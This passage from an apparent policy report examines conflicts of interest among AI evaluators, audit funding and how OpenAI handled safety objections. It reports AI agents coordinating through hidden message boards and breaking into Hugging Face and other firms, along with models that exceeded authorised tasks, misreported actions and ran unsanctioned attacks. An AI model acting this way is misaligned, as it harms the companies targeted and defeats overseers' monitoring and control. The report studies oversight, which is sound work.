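Gyges focuses on METR's ties to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a large charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

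In a later post, Bak-Coleman gives examples of conflicts of interest that the Forum's AEF-1 standard doesn't properly cover. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed this, but the standard's employment question covers only current employment by the developer, so METR could still answer no. In another case, a researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion later helped write a Transluce report evaluating one of the company's models.

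The job discussions are the most worrying of these examples because they resemble the cases where credit rating analysts were too generous to future employers. Disclosure lets readers discount the evaluator's views, but it doesn't remove the temptation. Bak-Coleman mentions a rule for American heart-disease guidelines that lets experts with relevant company ties join discussions but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator discussing a job could similarly share what she knows and leave the conclusions to her colleagues.

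Ties to a developer's rival might also make an evaluator harsher, which could mislead the public. Goodfire is assessing OpenAI's models, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar the work.

### How strong is the case?

Bak-Coleman shows that the field is closely connected, but he doesn't identify an evaluation that these ties distorted, let alone the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires. The public disagreement between METR and Anthropic in November is evidence against capture.

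The donors' interests also differ. A donor who has invested in Anthropic may want it to do well, while one who gives because she fears a catastrophe may welcome alarming results. METR could be both too friendly to developers and too worried about AI.

A shared outlook may affect what evaluators test more than how they score it. When developers share private information with outside evaluators, the tests mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, as well as deception by models, according to Brundage and colleagues. These risks deserve attention, but they are also the ones that many of the field's donors and the developers' own safety teams care about most. An outsider with a different background might spend more time on how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, for example. Comparing evaluators' results won't reveal a problem that all of them overlook.

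Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Christiano. METR, which investigated the incident, said Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the work had finished. That answers the most obvious objection, but it doesn't show when discussions about his joining began. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR.

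AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are mostly right. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its weaknesses might be, and a rule against hiring anyone with friends in the industry would exclude most of the people who know how to do the job. But while the shortage of experts explains why conflicts of interest are common, it doesn't make evaluators less biased towards their friends.

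The alternatives that Curi describes also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but then competitors would be evaluating each other. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for clients and may have fewer friends at the frontier developers, but as a business it would want its clients to come back.

### Changing who pays

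Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead outside auditor should own no shares directly in the company she audits and should disclose indirect interests, such as a fund that holds the company's stock. Other members of the team could own shares if they disclosed them. This compromise would keep more experts available, because many own shares in frontier developers. But it would also allow a junior auditor with a large shareholding to do most of the technical work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could become a "front" for someone else, and think requiring her to sign the findings might help.

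Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying too heavily on any one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers, so they suggest that AI may need a higher limit. A firm could also take on clients outside frontier AI, though it would then have to ensure that it wasn't helping the developers it audited in other ways.

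*Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain business if regulators adopted the paper's proposals, but several of the proposed rules would also restrict them.

Another proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), would have each leading developer contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure equals CAISSI's entire annual budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different company after a set period.

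The fund would remove a developer's power to reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging, although its central fund was only one part of the reform. Developers would still control access to their models. They could also threaten to stop paying if contributions were voluntary, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The fund would also become the field's most important customer, and an evaluator who annoyed its managers could lose work at every company.

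The fund's independence would depend largely on who ran it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to provide the initial funding, with civil society and industry advising the non-profit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the companies that paid into the fund also decided who qualified as an evaluator and what the tests should cover, they could regain much of the influence the fund was supposed to remove.

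Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, such as insurers, which have a financial interest in accurate risk estimates. But a catastrophe could cause losses too large for any insurer to cover, so insurers too would have little reason to care about the worst outcomes. Because the evidence on these payment models is thin, Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one.

### Would mandates enlarge the pool?

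Hiring may be a bigger problem than funding. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, said the group could raise the funds it needed but couldn't find enough skilled people, according to 金融界. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, but a non-profit can't offer shares that might multiply in value.

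In the short run, a law requiring developers to hire more evaluators would probably draw some of them from outside groups. METR and Apollo Research together employ about 50 to 55 people. If a mandate led 15 companies to hire ten evaluators each, and one in five came from METR or Apollo, the two groups would lose 30 people, more than half their staff. The remaining staff would have to check companies whose internal teams had just grown.

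The European code could make this worse. According to Brundage and colleagues, it excuses companies that sign it from getting independent external evaluations when they can't find qualified evaluators. Developers that hire the best people from outside groups could help create the shortage that excuses them, even if none of them intend to.

Over time, the same demand could attract new people. A student choosing a career, or a security tester at a bank, is more likely to learn how to evaluate AI models if many employers want that skill. Some of the people developers train will leave for non-profits and governments, as the Anthropic employee who joined METR did. More jobs outside the companies would also make it safer for the evaluators inside them to object.

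The effect also depends on which jobs the law creates. A company could recruit an internal auditor from an accounting or information security firm to check whether staff followed the release procedure, and this would barely affect METR. Someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities is much harder to replace. A mandate for ordinary auditors might therefore enlarge the pool of evaluators, while a mandate for expert model testers could mostly move existing testers between employers for the first few years.

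Lawmakers could reduce the drain by introducing the internal and external requirements together and making developers pay into a training fund for each evaluator they had to hire. The fund should train newcomers, because if METR can't fill a job at $503,000, giving employers more to spend on experienced evaluators would mostly raise those evaluators' salaries.

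## What has happened when safety staff inside AI companies objected?

Hiring more evaluators does little good if companies ignore the ones they have. Most public evidence about what happens when safety staff find a problem is about OpenAI, because a trial and a series of incidents in 2026 exposed how the company works. Far less is known about Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, so the evidence is a poor basis for ranking companies.

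### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the task the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

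Here all three steps seem to have worked. The tests found a problem, someone told people with the power to act, and the company cancelled a launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the cancellation came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt but doubted that it was one, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

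OpenAI gave up less than it seems, though, because it was cancelling an upgrade to a model it already sold, GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market. That same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also plans to build future versions on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. The episode is good evidence that the company will give up an upgrade, but weaker evidence that it would give up a flagship model with nothing to sell in its place.

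It isn't clear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. If the group recommended against release and the executives agreed, the evaluators had real influence. But the executives may have been anxious to avoid another scandal after a summer of incidents. In that case, the same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

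### What the safety committee can do

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above both the advisory group and the executives. Its powers come partly from a deal with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who set conditions when OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) controlled by a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Delaware secured.

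The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the thresholds in OpenAI's framework. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend board meetings and receives the information directors get. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Few of the bank risk committees that researchers have studied had comparable power to stop a product.

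At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its questions had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the reorganisation, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging. The details of the two delays aren't public. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

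Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time, so they depend on the company's employees to tell them what is wrong. At the time of the group's review, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the agreement required a second within a year of the reorganisation. Paul Christiano, another expert on AI risk, joined the committee in September, but an additional part-time member can't do the work of staff who read the incident logs.

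### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Those logs would have mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events, largely from OpenAI's disclosures. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, but didn't grasp what this meant. On June 27, staff handling the suspicious activity traced it to a test of hacking ability but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

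About 700 agents took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests.

OpenAI's staff detected part of the problem weeks early, and at least one warning reached people who could have recommended a halt. No public evidence suggests that an evaluator demanded a halt and a manager refused. The staff seem to have judged the activity tolerable, much as people at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant treated signs of a corroding reactor as routine. That judgment could equally reflect pressure to finish the tests or inexperience with something that had never happened before. Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable, though that is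 easier to conclude in hindsight.

It is also unknown whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier signs. The attack came out of an internal test, not a launch, so the power to halt a release is of little use against this kind of danger unless the committee hears about trouble early.

OpenAI responded more firmly once the attack was public. It slowed some of its training and asked METR to investigate.

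### Three dismissals

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on that investigation, and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that they had given confidential information to an outside safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

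A week later the researchers sent an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denies that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Its account, together with what each of them said publicly, gives this picture:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
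|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment (pursuing aims their developers don't intend); sought agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
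| Wang | Helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, opened a message by accident and reported this within minutes |

OpenAI disputed their version. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no specific reasons and didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

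Korbak and Balesni accept that they communicated extensively with outsiders, but they disagree with OpenAI about the rules. The company calls the rules clear, while the researchers say it was developing them during the investigation. Comparing the policies with the messages, and checking the dates on both, could probably settle much of this. Until somebody does that, it is reasonable to suspend judgment. A company may fairly dismiss an employee who shares a secret she had no right to share, even with a respectable evaluator, and employers often avoid discussing dismissals for legal reasons.

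Critics point to the timing. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed Wang two days after signing the White House Accord and less than three weeks after Sam Altman endorsed employee-like access for outside evaluators. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but Balesni's account supports their suspicion. But OpenAI had published guidelines on September 28 that promoted Wang's subject. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. That makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed her because it disliked her field, though they may still have quarreled over something she had said.

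The dismissals could weaken reporting even if OpenAI was right about all three people. Employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell embedded evaluators less. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally, before a security guard walked him out. California's whistleblower law wouldn't necessarily help, because it doesn't cover reports to an outside group such as METR. Requiring companies to give written reasons, which an independent body could review, would protect honest staff while still letting companies dismiss careless ones.

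The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four groups that OpenAI embedded in November. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. The November programme brought written rules, but some, such as the limits on Apollo Research's talks with employees, make candid conversation harder.

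### Teams that disappeared

OpenAI has also broken up entire safety teams. It created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

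At the Musk trial, Kolter gave the company's side, saying that about 200 people worked on safety in teams covering safeguards, alignment, investigations and other subjects. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, he added that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, both of which OpenAI had dissolved. Since he said only some of the research continued, there may still have been a real loss. Superalignment had a public promise of resources and leaders senior enough to complain when they didn't get them, which a researcher who joins an engineering group doesn't have.

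In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation. That explanation is more convincing in this case because the team mainly promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. Disbanding it probably had little effect on how OpenAI tests models.

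Disbanding a team therefore doesn't prove that a company has stopped caring about a risk. It would be more useful to know who inherited the team's budget and its right to object to a release. By this measure, the disputed end of the Preparedness team in August 2026 matters more than the end of Mission Alignment, because Preparedness assessed the dangers that could delay a launch.

### Resignations and public criticism

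People resign from AI companies for different reasons. Leike left in open protest. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left OpenAI later in 2024 because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and then co-wrote the AI auditing proposals discussed earlier. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people, including those at Anthropic, to let their values govern their actions, but he didn't identify a particular unsafe release.

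A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere, particularly if she gives up valuable shares, but it does little to show that she is right, because a sincere person can misjudge a risk or be rightly overruled. It also can't show that the company ignored her unless she describes what she reported, to whom, and what happened next.

The timing of a departure can also be misleading. One reason Not For Private Gain gives for doubting OpenAI's oversight is that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. He may have been unhappy with the company's precautions, but he can't have been reacting to the attack, since his announcement came first.

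Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified at the Musk trial and criticised a case involving the company's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She said the model posed no huge risk, but that the company needed processes it could rely on people to follow as the technology grew more powerful. Her testimony is believable partly because it also helped OpenAI a little. Under questioning by the company's lawyers, she accepted that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

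Silence from former staff is even harder to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. People who left quietly before then may have had no complaints, or may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

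Some employees have openly criticised their company while still working there. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public, but the four current OpenAI employees among them withheld their names. In October 2025, Achiam criticised OpenAI in a public post for sending legal demands to its critics, writing that he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He kept his job, and no public evidence links the post to the end of his team four months later.

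Korbak and his co-authors report that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier by 2026. This suggests that speaking out had become easier, but OpenAI itself had called for AI development to be paced, so signing carried much less risk than contradicting the company about one of its own models. The signers were also protected by their numbers, as an evaluator with an unwelcome test result would not be.

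### Checking the company's own verdict

Conflicts between staff and managers reveal little about the quality of assessments that cause no conflict. To judge those, an outsider has to repeat the work or at least examine it. In October 2026, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

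The result is mixed for internal evaluators. They reached a conclusion that a better-placed critic shares, and their employer let that critic see unflattering evidence and publish a harsh review. But a conclusion that relies on models having limited abilities stops holding as models improve. If Anthropic's staff kept using the same methods, they could correctly report low risk for several models in a row and then wrongly report it for a dangerous one.

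METR's November review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting followed much the same pattern. Two reviews by one group are too few to establish the consistent bias that capture requires. Immature methods and overconfidence could also explain the reports. If other reviewers found gaps that nearly always made the company look safer, capture would be a much better explanation.

Companies have also published embarrassing findings about their own models. According to Koch, OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and announced that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. That search and announcement count against the idea that Anthropic's safety staff only reassure. But nobody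 at Anthropic had noticed the break-ins when they happened, and they were easier to admit after OpenAI had admitted something worse.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents but only partly true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already announced that it was attacked, and Koch reports that outside investigators exposed at least one other case that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Voluntary disclosure seems most reliable when a company expects someone else to discover the failure.

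### Why the visible cases mislead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety staff at several companies raise 100 serious objections in a year, and that the companies act on 70 and ignore 30. If 2 of the 70 successes and 6 of the 30 failures become public, outsiders will see a failure rate of 75%, when the true rate is 30%. Public cases would be biased in this way if fixed problems stayed in engineers' notes while angry employees went to newspapers.

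Now suppose that companies announce 14 of their successes, and that confidentiality agreements or fear of dismissal keep all but one of the failures secret. Outsiders will see 14 successes and one failure. GPT-6.1 Astra would be among the successes, since a company has good reason to publicize that it was careful enough not to release a model.

Neither calculation includes the problems nobody objected to, and these may be the most important. An evaluator who has come to share the company's outlook doesn't resign or write an open letter. She counts the crashed tests as failures, as the invented evaluator Ruth did, and no dispute occurs. A company with no public conflicts could have excellent managers, or staff who have stopped looking for trouble. But three researchers who argue with their employer in public are at least not captured in the usual sense, whether or not they are right about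 the policies.

Better records would remove some of this bias. If companies logged each objection when someone raised it, along with the response, an auditor could sample them at random instead of relying on the cases someone chose to publicise.

### From voluntary roles to required ones

Companies created most of these jobs voluntarily, and a mandate could make such roles weaker or stronger. Developers that chose to hire evaluators presumably valued them more than a reluctant company would. If so, a required team at a reluctant company would have less influence than the teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, just as required risk committees at American banks seemed to achieve less than some voluntary ones. But a company can dissolve a team it created voluntarily. A law could have required OpenAI to keep a team with Preparedness's duties, or at least to tell a regulator who had taken them over.

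OpenAI's response to the first binding rules is some evidence of what mandates do. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain found this document weaker than OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. The newer framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also replaces a commitment to work with outside testers with a statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". And it largely excludes models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face trouble began in that kind of setting.

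OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, so its lawyers may simply have limited what it promises, as lawyers do with any enforceable commitment. The voluntary framework also remains in effect. Still, the framework written for the law omits the main responsibility of the advisory group, the internal body closest to the evaluators' work. When a mandate lets each company write its own duties, safety staff can end up with fewer enforceable powers than they already have in practice.

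The Safety and Security Committee is a more encouraging example. It existed before the attorneys general intervened, but their agreements fixed its power to halt a release and put that power outside the company's control. The attorneys general had leverage that most regulators lack, because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its reorganisation. The agreements also require a public annual report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, and the first was due in autumn 2026. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the committee has delayed a release, what staff it has, and what OpenAI told it before the Hugging Face attack.
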